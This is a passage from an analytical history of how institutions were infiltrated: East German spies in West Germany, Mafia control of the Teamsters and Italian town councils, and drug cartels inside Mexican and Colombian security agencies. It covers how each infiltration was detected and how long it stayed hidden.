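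The low conviction rate does not mean that the rest were innocent. Ordinary espionage could be prosecuted for only five years, and the German government learned of the CIA's films only in 1993. Bernd Schmidbauer, the chancellor's intelligence coordinator, then announced that all the agents would be in custody within weeks, which gave them warning. *Stand der Verfahren und Verurteilungen wegen Agententätigkeit* (Bundesregierung, 1995), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that a Constitutional Court ruling that May had ended the prosecution of some suspects, mainly East Germans who had worked from their own territory. Federal prosecutors brought six indictments for East German espionage in 1996 and two in 1997 (Bundesregierung, 1998).

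Some of the 1,134 may never have been agents. The HVA's officers classified their own contacts, and some of the people they used did not know whom they were talking to. The figure of 1,553 is a count of the people the HVA regarded as its agents. Joachim Lampe, a federal prosecutor, titled one section of his 1999 review of the cases "The sources are unmasked". A later historian, Georg Herbstritt, has been more cautious and stresses the gaps in the files.

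### The main cases

Günter Guillaume was the most famous of these agents, and the Verfassungsschutz, West Germany's counterintelligence service, identified him without help from the archives. He and his wife Christel arrived in Frankfurt in 1956 posing as refugees, and he made a career in the Social Democratic Party. Before the chancellor's office hired him in 1970, a security check turned up an old report that a man of his name had gone west to spy. Officials questioned him and hired him anyway. By 1973 he was a personal aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt. That spring the Verfassungsschutz matched him to radio messages from the 1950s, in which the HVA had sent birthday greetings to an agent and his family. It told Brandt of its suspicions at the end of May and left Guillaume in his job while it gathered evidence. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned two weeks later.

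Guillaume delivered much less than his fame suggests. SIRA lists 45 reports from him, two of them speeches already in print. Müller-Enbergs rates an agent code-named "Fichtel" well above him. Police questioned "Fichtel" in the early 1980s because an HVA instructor had stayed in his flat, and he persuaded them that the man was a tourist looking for a room. A court convicted "Fichtel" after reunification.

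Gabriele Gast and Rainer Rupp both became agents as students. The HVA recruited Gast in 1968, and in 1973 she joined the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), West Germany's foreign intelligence service, where she rose to a senior rank. Eichner, a former Stasi colonel who edited a sympathetic book about her, attributes her exposure in 1990 to a traitor within the HVA. A court sentenced her to six years and nine months.

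Rupp, code-named "Topas", joined NATO's headquarters in Brussels in 1977 and passed on some of the alliance's most sensitive planning papers. In early 1990 Heinz Busch, a deputy department head in the HVA, defected to the BND and told it that a source called "Topas" existed. Nobody could identify the source until the CIA's films became available. Police arrested Rupp in July 1993.

Klaus Kuron and Joachim Krase worked in the West German services responsible for catching such agents. Kuron handled double agents for the Verfassungsschutz, East German spies who had agreed to work for West Germany. Short of money and passed over for promotion, he offered himself to the HVA in 1981 and betrayed these agents to East Berlin. He gave himself up in October 1990, when the HVA no longer existed. Krase was deputy head of military counterintelligence. He worked for the Stasi from about 1970, retired in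 1984 and died in 1988, two years before he was exposed.

Karl-Heinz Kurras, a West Berlin policeman, stayed hidden longest. He volunteered to the Stasi in 1955 and later served in a squad that hunted for East German agents. On 2 June 1967 he shot dead Benno Ohnesorg, an unarmed student, at a protest against a visit by the Shah of Iran. The killing radicalised many West German students. After the shooting, the Stasi broke off contact with Kurras, and the courts acquitted him. In May 2009 Müller-Enbergs and a colleague published his Stasi file, which had been in the archive since the early 1990s. They found no evidence that the Stasi had ordered the shooting.

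| Agent | First act inside the institution | First recorded warning | Discovery | End of access | Hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume | 1957 (party), 1970 (chancellor's office) | 1950s | May 1973 | April 1974 | 16 years, or 3 in the chancellor's office |
| Gast | 1973 | None on the public record | 1990 | 1990 | 17 years |
| Kuron | 1981 | None on the public record | October 1990 | October 1990 | 9 years |
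| Krase | About 1970 | None on the public record | 1990 | 1984 | About 20 years |
| Rupp | 1977 | 1990 | 1993 | 1993 | 16 years |
| Kurras | 1955 | None on the public record | 2009 | 1967, when the Stasi dropped him | 54 years |

Guillaume was the only one of these agents whom West German counterintelligence uncovered on its own. The others were exposed because East Germany collapsed, so the time they stayed hidden mostly reflects how long East Germany lasted. If it had survived, Gast, Kuron and Rupp might have spied until they retired, as Krase did.

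### What the penetration achieved

The HVA tried at least once to change a decision at the top of West German politics. In April 1972 the opposition tried to replace Brandt as chancellor but got only 247 of the 249 votes it needed. Julius Steiner, an opposition member of parliament, later admitted that he had abstained, and Wolf wrote in his memoirs that the HVA had paid him 50,000 marks. Steiner's vote alone would not have changed the result. Many accounts attribute the other missing vote to Leo Wagner, but Müller-Enbergs traces that claim to a single former HVA officer, and Herbstritt published reasons to doubt it in 2011. Two years after the vote, the exposure of an HVA agent led Brandt to resign.

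Hubertus Knabe, another historian of the Stasi, concluded from the number of agents that East Germany had infiltrated West Germany so deeply that West German history needed rewriting. Müller-Enbergs disagrees, arguing that the network was far too small for such deep infiltration and served mainly to steal technology and warn the East German leadership of threats. Most of its agents copied documents and could not steer the institutions they worked in.

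The leadership in East Berlin also made little use of what it received. Reports reached the party only through the minister for state security, who decided what to pass on, and Wolf complained in 1998 that the Politburo had never discussed important findings. Most of the material went to the KGB. Douglas Selvage and Walter Süß studied the Stasi's part in the East–West negotiations on European security and concluded that its agents had no direct influence on the talks.

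The military material may have had a calming effect. Norbert Moser, a West German air force officer who spied from 1957 to 1975, supplied planning documents that gave the Warsaw Pact grounds to believe that NATO was not planning an attack. Rupp, Rehbaum and Eichner go further in *Militärspionage*, claiming that HVA spying helped to keep a rough military balance between the blocs. Rupp was himself a spy and the other two were HVA officers, so their account needs independent support.

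*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the Stasi's records of information from West German industry between 1970 and 1989. It compares the flow of this information with changes in the gap between East and West German total factor productivity, which is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in sectors that received more intelligence. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working-paper version stated the result as a gap that would have been 9.5% larger.

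The HVA probably spied hardest in industries that East German planners already meant to expand, so investment might explain some of the gain. Glitz and Meyersson's result held when they tested it against other channels of technology transfer, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. They also found that a small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, particularly in sectors where West Germany had less of a lead.

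## Mafia control of unions and town councils

Most HVA agents could copy an institution's papers but could not direct what it did. Cosa Nostra, the American Mafia, directed large trade unions for decades, with much less secrecy than any spy would need. James Jacobs, a law professor at New York University, wrote much of the history of this control. His main case is the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, which was the largest private-sector union in the United States when the government sued it in 1988. *Breaking the Devil's Pact* (Jacobs and Cooperman, 2011) traces the mob's involvement in the union back to the early twentieth century.

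### How Cosa Nostra ran the Teamsters

The mob started with union locals, the branches to which members belong. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, crime bosses in Northeastern and Midwestern cities gained influence over locals through violence, threats and deals with union officers. A local was worth controlling because it negotiated with employers and ran the hiring hall, which sent members to jobs. Its officers could threaten a strike against a firm that refused to pay them, and could deny work to members who complained.

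Some employers profited from mafia control of unions. In a sweetheart contract, a union official accepts poor terms for the members in return for a bribe, so the employer saves on wages and has no reason to report it. Officials also took money to prevent or end strikes. In 1962 a grand jury charged Jimmy Hoffa, then president of the Teamsters, with taking thousands of dollars from a trucking company for settling a costly strike. The trial ended in a hung jury, and another jury later convicted him of tampering with the first.

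Violence helped the mafia keep control of Local 560, a New Jersey union local that represented more than 10,000 truckers. Anthony Provenzano, a member of the Genovese crime family, became its president in 1958, and his brothers took over in turn when he went to prison. Several people who crossed the family were murdered, including the local's secretary-treasurer, Anthony Castellito. The brothers took millions of dollars through inflated salaries, embezzlement, kickbacks and loans to their own businesses.

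Control of enough Teamsters locals brought control of the national union, because until 1991 delegates, rather than ordinary members, elected its leaders at a convention every five years. In 1955 Johnny Dioguardi, of the Lucchese family, helped set up several "paper" locals in New York, which existed mainly to cast votes. Those votes won Hoffa the support of the city's joint council, the body that coordinates its locals, and he became national president in 1957. According to Jacobs (2011), Mafia bosses approved or selected Hoffa and his successors Frank Fitzsimmons, Roy Williams and Jackie Presser. Williams later said of Nick Civella, the Kansas City boss, "if I didn't want to get killed, I was his boy".

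The mob's most valuable union asset was the Central States Pension Fund, which held the retirement money of Teamsters across the Midwest. In 1951 Hoffa gave the fund's insurance business to an agency owned by Allen Dorfman, whose father was an associate of the Chicago crime family. Under Hoffa, the fund lent money to hotels, casinos and shopping centres that the mob controlled. In return, the mob supported his rise in the union.

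### Thirty years as an open secret

From 1957 to 1959 a Senate committee under John McClellan, with Robert Kennedy as its counsel, held televised hearings on union corruption. More than a million households watched. The AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, expelled the Teamsters in 1957, and in 1959 Congress passed a law regulating how unions govern themselves. More than twenty people were later convicted, among them Dave Beck, Jimmy Hoffa's predecessor as Teamsters president. By then anyone who read a newspaper could know that gangsters had power over the Teamsters.

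Organised crime kept its influence over the Teamsters for another three decades. In 1986 the President's Commission on Organized Crime, which Ronald Reagan had set up, reported that organised crime had influence in at least 38 of the largest Teamster locals and joint councils. It also found that organised crime had firmly influenced the union's national leaders since the 1950s. Subversion is an open secret when many people know about it but nobody able to end it acts.

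The four dates come out differently for the locals and for the national leadership.

| | Teamster locals | National leadership |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Late 1920s | 1951 (pension fund) or 1955 (paper locals) |
| First warning | By 1937, when Dioguardi went to prison for extorting money from truckers | 1957 |
| Discovery | 1957 | 1957 |
| Removal | Incomplete in 2010 | 1989 to 1991 |
| Hidden period | About 30 years | 2 to 6 years |
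| Removal period | More than 50 years | 32 to 34 years |

In both columns, removal took longer than discovery. Thirty years is a high estimate of how long the control of the locals stayed hidden, because the truckers who paid and the members who were beaten knew about it much earlier.

The 1957 discovery date is the weak point, because discovery requires someone able to act on it. Prosecutors in 1957 could jail individuals but had no legal means to take a whole union away from the people who controlled it. Congress created one in 1970 with the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Counting from 1970 would make the hidden and removal periods much closer in length, at about forty years and at least forty years for the locals, and 15 to 19 years and 19 to 21 years for the national leadership. But Congress had heard the evidence in 1957 and could have passed such a law then,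 so 1957 seems the better date.

Most of the 32 years between the hearings and the settlement passed before anyone tried the remedy that worked. The law did not exist for the first thirteen years, and for the next twelve prosecutors did not use its civil provisions against a union. They then took six years to get from the first local, Local 560, to the national union, and the settlement followed within a year.

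### Why exposure did not end it

Five men led the Teamsters between 1952 and 1988, not counting one caretaker, and juries convicted three of them. Presser died before his trial on charges of embezzling union funds, and the Labor Department forced Fitzsimmons off the pension fund's board. But each time a president fell, the crime families had a say in choosing the next one, whereas Ames had nobody to take his place and his arrest ended his spying. When it became clear in 1982 that a jury would convict Williams, bosses in Cleveland, Chicago and New York began negotiating over his successor and settled on Presser. When Hoffa went to prison, Fitzsimmons took over, and the bosses found him easier to handle. After his release, Hoffa campaigned to return, promising to rid the union of the mob, and the bosses warned him off. He disappeared in July 1975, and most people assume the Mafia killed him.

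Members had good reason to keep quiet. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group, had campaigned since 1976 against corruption and for direct elections. In 1983 a squad of Presser's supporters broke up its annual convention, and he said publicly that there should be more of that. The group kept its membership list secret. Other members did not much mind who ran the union. Hoffa remained popular after his conviction, and many drivers probably thought a corrupt leader was worth having if he won good contracts.

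The union also had political support in Washington. President Nixon commuted Hoffa's sentence in a deal that brought him the union's endorsement in 1972, and the Teamsters were almost the only union to endorse Reagan. When news spread that the Justice Department was preparing to sue the union, 264 members of Congress signed a petition against the lawsuit without having seen the complaint. Some may have sincerely feared government control of unions, which has an ugly history in other countries. Jacobs and Cooperman call this objection highly cynical because the union was hardly free.

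The government's knowledge of the Mafia's influence did not end it either. Presser was an FBI informant, and his information helped convict Williams and other rivals. The FBI's source at the top of the union was also a president the Mafia had approved.

### What the court could do that prosecutors could not

The FBI's explanatory page *Labor Racketeering* argues for civil suits because they "attack the entire corrupt entity", whereas individuals removed by criminal cases "can easily be replaced". Under RICO's civil provisions, the government asks a judge, sitting without a jury, for orders to prevent future crimes. It has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and it can use old convictions as evidence. If it wins, the court can appoint officers to reform the union and keep them there for years.

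In a full trusteeship, the court's appointee runs the union. The judge in the Local 560 case replaced the whole executive board with a trustee in 1986, and the local stayed under court control until 1999. Rudolph Giuliani, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, sought narrower control when he sued the national Teamsters in June 1988, because a trustee handling bargaining and grievances across North America would have had little time for reform. The union settled in March 1989. Under the consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces, the sitting national officers gave up their posts. Court-appointed officers took over union discipline and supervised the elections, while the union still ran everything else.

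Unlike prosecutors, the disciplinary officers could expel a member for associating with gangsters, which is not a crime, or for refusing to answer questions about them. This reduced the supply of replacements. Between July 1989 and November 2010 the officers brought or recommended charges against 668 Teamsters from 138 locals. More than half left the union permanently, by expulsion or agreement. The officers expelled 25 people for belonging to a crime family and 61 for knowingly associating with one, and 54 locals went into trusteeship. Only about a fifth of the cases explicitly involved organised crime, and the largest group concerned misuse of union money.

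The union's leaders soon regretted the settlement and fought it in court. Judge David Edelstein issued hundreds of orders and opinions, and barred anyone from litigating over the settlement in any other court. Jacobs and Cooperman think the effort would have stalled without that bar. They also count more than twenty civil RICO suits against unions since 1982. The government succeeded in court in all of them, but some did not work in practice. Some monitors had too little power, money or time, and a local in Philadelphia had to go back into trusteeship.

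Free elections did less than the reformers had hoped. In December 1991 Teamsters members elected Ron Carey, an outsider, as president. After his re-election in 1996, investigators found that his campaign had used union money, and the review board that had taken over discipline expelled him. Three-quarters of members did not return a ballot. When members of Local 560 could at last vote freely, they chose a nephew of the Provenzano brothers. Jacobs and Cooperman conclude that the government was right to take over discipline but had been too confident that honest elections would keep racketeers out.

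It is hard to say how much the decree contributed to the mob's decline. By 1988 prosecutors had already put scores of its leaders in prison, so the court was removing the allies of a weakened organisation. By 2011 there was no evidence that Cosa Nostra still influenced the choice of national officers, but in 2010 alone the review board had charged three Teamsters, each with belonging to a different crime family. In 2015 the Justice Department and the union agreed to end the decree after a five-year transition, which finished in 2020, but to keep independent disciplinary officers and supervised elections. The decree had by then cost well over $100 million, nearly all of it from members' dues.

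### The Laborers' union

In an essay for the website Rorotoko, Jacobs writes that the mob had built its place in the legitimate economy on the Teamsters, the Longshoremen, the hotel workers and the Laborers' International Union, which represents construction labourers. The President's Commission had focused its report on the same four unions. In New York, Ralph Scopo, a soldier in the Colombo family, headed the Laborers' council of concrete workers and extorted money from construction companies. After a jury convicted him, prosecutors sued his local, Local 6A, in 1986. Sixteen of the 25 officers of the local and the council resigned, and a trustee ran the local for five years.

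In November 1994 the Justice Department showed the national union's leaders a draft RICO complaint. In February 1995 it agreed to let the union reform itself, though the government could still go to court if it was dissatisfied. The union hired outside lawyers and a former FBI official as its own investigators, prosecutor and judge. In 1999 the union's hearing officer cleared its president, Arthur Coia, of charges of mob ties but fined him over the purchase of a Ferrari. Coia left office at the end of that year, shortly before pleading guilty to tax fraud.

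This was quicker than the Teamster decree and much less bitter, perhaps because the Laborers' leaders had watched the Teamsters fight for five years and lose. The union also paid the people who judged its president, so their verdict on him is weaker evidence than a court's would have been. Even so, Coia left 13 years after the commission's 1986 report, although the union's problem was already public. Jacobs (2006), in *Mobsters, Unions, and Feds*, credits the government with substantial progress in all four national unions but does not claim victory.

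### Italian councils dissolved for mafia infiltration

A 1991 law lets the Italian government dissolve a town council when evidence emerges that its members' direct or indirect links to organised crime compromise free elections or sound administration. Nobody has to be convicted first. Police or magistrates inform the prefect, who represents the interior ministry in the province. The prefect appoints a commission, which has up to three months to examine the council's work and write a report. If the interior minister and the cabinet agree, the president signs a decree, and outside commissioners run the town until new elections, usually about two years later. Of 97 investigations opened between 2010 and 2016, 69 ended in dissolution.

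*Organized Crime, Captured Politicians, and the Allocation of Public Resources* (Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco, 2022) reports that the Italian government had dissolved councils for mafia infiltration 327 times by April 2021, and there have been more dissolutions since. Of the 327, 293 were in Calabria, Campania and Sicily. In about 27% of cases, elected officials themselves belonged to a criminal group. One town's deputy mayor was the son of the local mafioso. More often the clan had no members on the council and relied on a friendly councillor, vote-buying or a pre-election deal with the mayor.

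The government often has to dissolve the same town's council more than once. *Organized Crime and Economic Growth* (Fenizia and Saggio, 2023) counts 245 dissolutions in 194 towns between 1991 and 2016. The government dissolved the councils of 35 towns twice and eight towns three times, together more than a fifth of the towns. That share will rise, because towns with a first dissolution shortly before 2016 had little time to have a second.

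These cases give no good figure for how long infiltration stayed hidden, because investigators seldom know when it began. Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco date it from the election of the last council before the dissolution. That is a sensible rule for a study of budgets, but it limits the hidden period to a single council's term, so a clan that had controlled a town for thirty years would appear in their data as a newcomer.

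Fenizia and Saggio studied how local economies developed after 211 of the dissolutions. They matched each town with a similar one in another region whose council the government had never dissolved, and compared the two using social security records that cover every private firm outside farming with at least one employee. Before the dissolutions, the matched towns followed similar trends. Nine years afterwards, the towns with dissolved councils had 16.9% more people in formal employment and 9.4% more firms than their matches, and industrial property prices were 15% higher. Average wages were 4.6% lower, mainly because many of the new workers had low-paid jobs.

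More money from Rome does not seem to explain the gains, since Fenizia and Saggio found no increase in transfers. Better administrators seem to explain only a small part, since dissolutions for reasons unrelated to the mafia produced only about a fifth of the effect. New firms appeared mostly in industries where the mafia is strong, such as construction and waste disposal. Growth began in the third year, around the time of the new elections, and there was almost none in towns that re-elected many of the same politicians. That fits what happened in Local 560, though voters may also have been more willing to replace their politicians in towns where the clan was already weak.

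### Finding infiltration in a town's budget

Di Cataldo and Mastrorocco studied how infiltrated councils used public money before they were dissolved, using yearly accounts from 1998 to 2016 for towns in Calabria, Campania and Sicily. They compared each infiltrated council with earlier councils in the same town and with towns whose councils were never dissolved, and left out the years after dissolution.

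Total spending did not change, but infiltrated councils put about 14% more of their investment into construction and waste management, the industries in which clans own firms. They also collected about 20% less of the waste tax they had forecast. Waste collection did not improve with the extra money, which may be one reason residents were less willing to pay. An auditor who checked only for overspending would not have noticed any of this.

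It might therefore be possible to find unreported infiltrated councils by looking for others with the same pattern. Officials mostly did not pick out the dissolved councils for their odd accounts, which would have made the pattern circular. According to Fenizia and Saggio, dissolutions usually begin with police investigations of something else, and poor finances do not trigger them. In one case, a mafia boss had been guest of honour at the wedding of a politician's relative. Some circularity may remain, because the prefect's commission examines a council's dealings before it reports, and councils with tidy contracts may be among the 28 that were investigated but not dissolved. But some of the supposedly clean towns in the comparison were probably infiltrated too, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

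Honest causes can also produce the same figures. A small town's construction budget jumps whenever it builds a school, and poor residents fall behind with their taxes. VoxEU's *Mafia and public spending* describes the same ambiguity in Sicily, where subsidies to firms were much larger in places with more mafia crime. Either the mafia was diverting the money, or the state was deliberately sending more of it to places where the mafia was strong.

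A budget test could also flag more clean councils than infiltrated ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one southern council in ten is infiltrated without anyone having reported it, and that the test flags 60% of those councils and 20% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 councils, it would flag 60 infiltrated ones and 180 clean ones, so three-quarters of the flagged councils would be clean. The test would still be useful for deciding where to send inspectors, since a flagged council would be two and a half times as likely as the average one to be infiltrated, but it would be a very poor basis for dissolving a council.

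Such a test would also find only the kind of infiltration that the police have already found, because its pattern comes from councils that were caught. It would miss a clan that made its money from drugs and wanted only silence from the town hall, since that clan would leave no trace in the construction budget.

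## Drug cartels inside the security ministries of Mexico and Colombia

A clan that captures a town hall to get its contracts may leave a trace in the accounts. But when a drug cartel buys the head of an anti-drug agency to use the agency's power to arrest people, the arrest figures by which governments judge the agency may improve.

### How a cartel uses an enforcement agency

The cartel pays the chief mainly so that his officers leave its loads and warehouses alone. When he cannot stop an operation because the army or a foreign agency is running it, he can still warn the cartel. He can also send his officers after its rivals, often using addresses from the cartel, which knows the trade better than the police do. To keep this going, he needs control of promotions, because he cannot supervise every airport and highway himself. He appoints commanders who will not ask questions and transfers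 the ones who do.

Suppose four cartels of equal size share a country's drug trade, and an honest agency arrests 100 traffickers a year, 25 from each. A captured agency arrests nobody from the cartel that pays it, but uses that cartel's tips to arrest 40 from each of the others, for a total of 120. All 120 are real traffickers, so an auditor who checked the arrests one by one would find nothing wrong.

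The bias appears only when someone sorts the arrests by cartel. If a cartel has a quarter of the trade and arrests are independent, the chance that none of ten major arrests involves its members is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. For twenty arrests it is 0.3%. In practice, one informer can lead police to a dozen members of the same group, so arrests are not independent and a lopsided record is weaker evidence of bias than these figures suggest.

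In 2010, journalists at the American broadcaster NPR did this kind of sorting with about 2,600 arrests that Mexican federal prosecutors had announced since late 2006. Of those arrested, 44% belonged to the Gulf cartel or the Zetas, its former armed wing, and 12% to the Sinaloa cartel, which was the country's largest trafficking group. The government denied favouring any cartel. The Zetas were also exceptionally violent, so an honest police chief might have gone after them first.

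### General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, 1997

Gutiérrez Rebollo became head of Mexico's anti-drug institute, the INCD, on 9 December 1996, according to the Transnational Institute, a research organisation in Amsterdam. He was a career soldier who had commanded troops in Guadalajara, a trafficking hub, where his best-known success was the 1995 arrest of Héctor "El Güero" Palma, a Sinaloa cartel leader. Barry McCaffrey, the White House drug policy chief, praised Gutiérrez Rebollo's integrity.

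Yet the general had never acted against the Juárez cartel or its leader, Amado Carrillo Fuentes, as the defence minister, Enrique Cervantes, indicated when he announced the charges (Los Angeles Times, 1997). *An 'Honest' General Takes a Fall*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the government could have noticed this before it appointed him. The information was public, but officials had looked only at whom he had arrested.

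The general was exposed after the authorities received a tip about his move to a Mexico City apartment that seemed beyond his lawful means, The Spokesman-Review reported. Military investigators found that an employee of Carrillo Fuentes had provided the apartment. Cervantes summoned the general to his office shortly before midnight on 6 February 1997, and the government announced his dismissal twelve days later.

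This evidence was fairly strong because investigators could trace the apartment without relying on a trafficker's word. A court convicted him, but he maintained that the army had turned on him because his own inquiries were getting close to powerful people.

He lasted 59 days as drug chief, but his collusion probably stayed hidden for several years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Efforts to Dust the Cocaine Off Its Hands Elude Mexico* cited officials who said he had already protected Carrillo Fuentes in earlier posts. The date he started is unknown.

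Mexico's attorney general dissolved the INCD on 30 April 1997 and announced new units with vetted staff, according to *Mexican Institutional Reorganization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, a government report. Vetting did not end the infiltration. Iván Reyes Arzate later commanded a federal police unit whose members the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had vetted and trained, and he passed its information to traffickers. He pleaded guilty in the United States.

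### Operación Limpieza, 2008

In July 2008 Mexican prosecutors began Operación Limpieza ("Operation Cleanup"), an investigation of officials who were selling information to the Beltrán Leyva brothers, traffickers who had just split from the Sinaloa cartel. The main target was SIEDO, the organised crime unit in the attorney general's office. According to a U.S. Embassy cable, over thirty officials had been arrested or dismissed by that autumn. The most senior was Noé Ramírez Mandujano, who had run SIEDO for twenty months before resigning in July.

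A cartel member accused Ramírez of taking bribes, but accounts of the amount differed. The embassy understood that he had taken $450,000 a month, while the *Los Angeles Times* article *Mexico traffickers bribed former anti-drug chief, officials say* put the total at $450,000. According to the blog My Word Is My Weapon (2009), which drew on the Mexican magazine *Proceso*, the DEA had reported in March 2008 that other SIEDO officials were receiving up to the same sum each month, and Ramírez had ordered surveillance of one of them.

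Ramírez spent more than four years in prison before a judge acquitted him in April 2013, finding that the main witness had lied and that prosecutors might have fabricated evidence (Associated Press' *Mexico judge acquits ex-drug czar linked to cartel*). Justice in Mexico (2013), a research project that follows the Mexican courts, noted that another senior defendant went free two days later. Given his acquittal, Ramírez's case should not count as a period of hidden infiltration.

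Acquittals in Mexico do not establish the facts either. In May 2009 federal police arrested more than thirty officials in the state of Michoacán for alleged cartel ties, and within two years all of them were free. Ferreyra's *The Michoacanazo* treats the affair as a case of wrongdoing in the federal judiciary. If prosecutors invent evidence and judges release guilty people, outsiders can learn little from either a charge or an acquittal.

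### Genaro García Luna, 2001 to 2012

García Luna headed Mexico's Federal Investigative Agency from 2001 to 2005 and was secretary of public security, in charge of the federal police, from 2006 to 2012. US officials regarded him as an ally. In February 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted him of helping the Sinaloa cartel throughout that time in return for millions of dollars.

The prosecutors' account in the U.S. Justice Department's *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced* includes almost every part of the mechanism described above. Federal police let shipments through and leaked news of investigations. They escorted traffickers, lent them uniforms and badges, helped unload cocaine at Mexico City's airport, and helped the cartel attack its rivals. Witnesses described cash handovers at a car wash in Guadalajara and at a French restaurant across the street from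 the American embassy. The bribes grew as the cartel did, so Garcia Luna had a financial interest in its success.

In 2008 a senior federal police commander, Javier Herrera Valles, wrote letters to President Felipe Calderón complaining about failed operations and irregular promotions under García Luna. Prosecutors jailed Herrera that November on the testimony of protected witnesses, and he stayed in prison for almost four years. In 2010 the journalist Anabel Hernández published a book accusing García Luna of protecting the Sinaloa cartel, but García Luna remained in office until Calderón's term ended.

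The accusation reached a court that could act on it in November 2018, when Jesús Zambada, a cartel member, testified at the New York trial of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán that he had handed García Luna suitcases of cash. By then García Luna had lived in the United States for six years and had applied for citizenship. American agents arrested him in Texas in December 2019. The hidden period lasted about 17 years, from 2001 to Zambada's testimony, and García Luna had already left office when it ended.

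The case rested largely on traffickers' testimony, and the defence stressed that the jury had seen no recording or photograph of a bribe. Judge Brian Cogan sentenced García Luna to 460 months in October 2024. Cogan called García Luna's good works a "smokescreen" (Bloomberg, 2024). He also found that García Luna had tried to bribe fellow inmates to testify falsely in his favour.

On appeal, Genaro García Luna's lawyers argue that at least four witnesses lied and that prosecutors withheld evidence (Latin Times' *Genaro García Luna's Attorneys Request Hearing to Defend Appeal in Corruption Case*). Prosecutors reply that they gave the defence more than a million documents. The appeals court set oral argument for the second week of November 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya hay nueva fecha para audiencia para Genaro García Luna en Nueva York* (2026).

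### General Salvador Cienfuegos, a case nobody tried

Cienfuegos was Mexico's defence minister from 2012 to 2018. American agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport in October 2020 on a secret indictment from August 2019. Prosecutors alleged that he took bribes between 2015 and 2017 to protect the H-2 cartel, an offshoot of the Beltrán Leyva group. Their evidence included thousands of intercepted phone messages between traffickers, so they depended less on cooperating witnesses than García Luna's prosecutors did.

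Mexico's government, which had known nothing of the investigation, protested and threatened to restrict the DEA's work in the country. A month after the arrest, the Justice Department dropped the charges. Mexico News Daily reported that the acting head prosecutor, Seth DuCharme, stood by the case and said the decision had come from the top of the department, including Attorney General William Barr. Cienfuegos flew home, and Mexican prosecutors cleared him less than two months later. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador accused the DEA of fabricating the evidence.

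No court tested the messages in which two traffickers discussed a general's help. The messages do not prove that he gave it, since someone may have been using his name. But Mexican prosecutors cleared him too quickly for their decision to carry much weight, and the United States dropped the charges for diplomatic reasons. The case is best left out of any count of guilty or innocent officials.

### Ismael Zambada's plea and the Sinaloa indictment

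Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, who founded the Sinaloa cartel with Guzmán, pleaded guilty in Brooklyn in August 2025. He had been in the drug trade since 1969. Latin Times reported that he told the court his organisation had paid police, military commanders and politicians, and that "it goes back to the very beginning". President Claudia Sheinbaum responded that anything he said about Mexico needed evidence.

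Zambada had less reason to please prosecutors than most such witnesses because he faced a mandatory life sentence, although they had already agreed not to seek the death penalty. His statement supports the view that corruption lasted for half a century, but he named no officials in court and gave no dates for individual cases.

In April 2026 American prosecutors charged ten current and former officials of the state of Sinaloa, including the governor, Rubén Rocha Moya. They allege that Guzmán's sons, known as the Chapitos, helped Rocha Moya win the 2021 election by kidnapping and intimidating rivals, and that he promised the sons protection (U.S. Justice Department, *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged*). He also allegedly assured them that he would appoint officials friendly to their business (Scannell and Rios, 2026, *US charges governor of Mexico’s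 Sinaloa state and 9 others*). Rocha Moya denies the allegations.

If prosecutors are right, the cartel secured control of appointments in Rocha Moya's government before he took office. It is hard to say how long this stayed hidden, because according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. indicts Mexican governor on drug trafficking charges* (2026), rumours of criminal ties had followed him since he took office, and observers thought his friendship with López Obrador protected him.

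Prosecutors say they also have handwritten lists of monthly bribes, seized in Mexico, with officials' names, aliases and posts (The Bureau's *Federal Prosecutors Charge Sinaloa's Governor, a Senator, a Mayor* (2026)). Such lists are harder to tailor to a prosecutor's needs than testimony, but they record only what a cartel bookkeeper believed he was paying officials, and a middleman could have kept the money.

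General Gerardo Mérida Sánchez, the state's security secretary from September 2023 to December 2024, surrendered at the Arizona border in May 2026 and pleaded not guilty. By December, according to Noroeste's *Departamento de Justicia de EU suma a un décimo fiscal anticorrupción*, American officials had confirmed that he was joining the cooperating witness programme. Rocha Moya was on leave. Mexico had rejected the American requests for arrests, and its attorney general, who had summoned the ten to testify, said she was still waiting for evidence. None of the ten has stood trial yet.

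### Colombia: a president's campaign and the Cali cartel

Colombia also had selective enforcement in the early 1990s. While police hunted Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, the rival Cali cartel financed Los Pepes, a vigilante group that killed his associates and passed information to his pursuers. Police shot Escobar dead in December 1993, a major success for Colombian drug enforcement that also left the Cali cartel dominant.

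Six months later Ernesto Samper won the presidential election. Within days his defeated opponent, Andrés Pastrana, released recordings in which Cali leaders discussed millions of dollars for Samper's campaign. The chief prosecutor closed the case that August. His successor reopened it in 1995, using cheques and accounts that police had seized from the cartel's accountant, Guillermo Pallomari. The affair became known as the 8000 Process, after the number of the case file.

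Samper's campaign treasurer, Santiago Medina, confessed, as did Fernando Botero, who had run the campaign and then become defence minister. Botero's appointment had put a man who had handled cartel money in charge of the armed forces and the police. Both men said Samper had known, but they were under arrest and hoping for lighter treatment. Samper has always said the money came in without his knowledge. Because of the cheques, the payments are much more certain than whether he knew about them.

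In June 1996 Colombia's lower house, several of whose members were themselves under investigation, voted 111 to 43 to clear President Samper. The evidence had come out before he took office, so there was no hidden period worth measuring, but he still served his full four-year term, which ended in August 1998. The cartel got less for its money than it had hoped, since in 1995 Samper's police, under heavy pressure from Washington, arrested the brothers who led it.

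### The DAS and the paramilitaries

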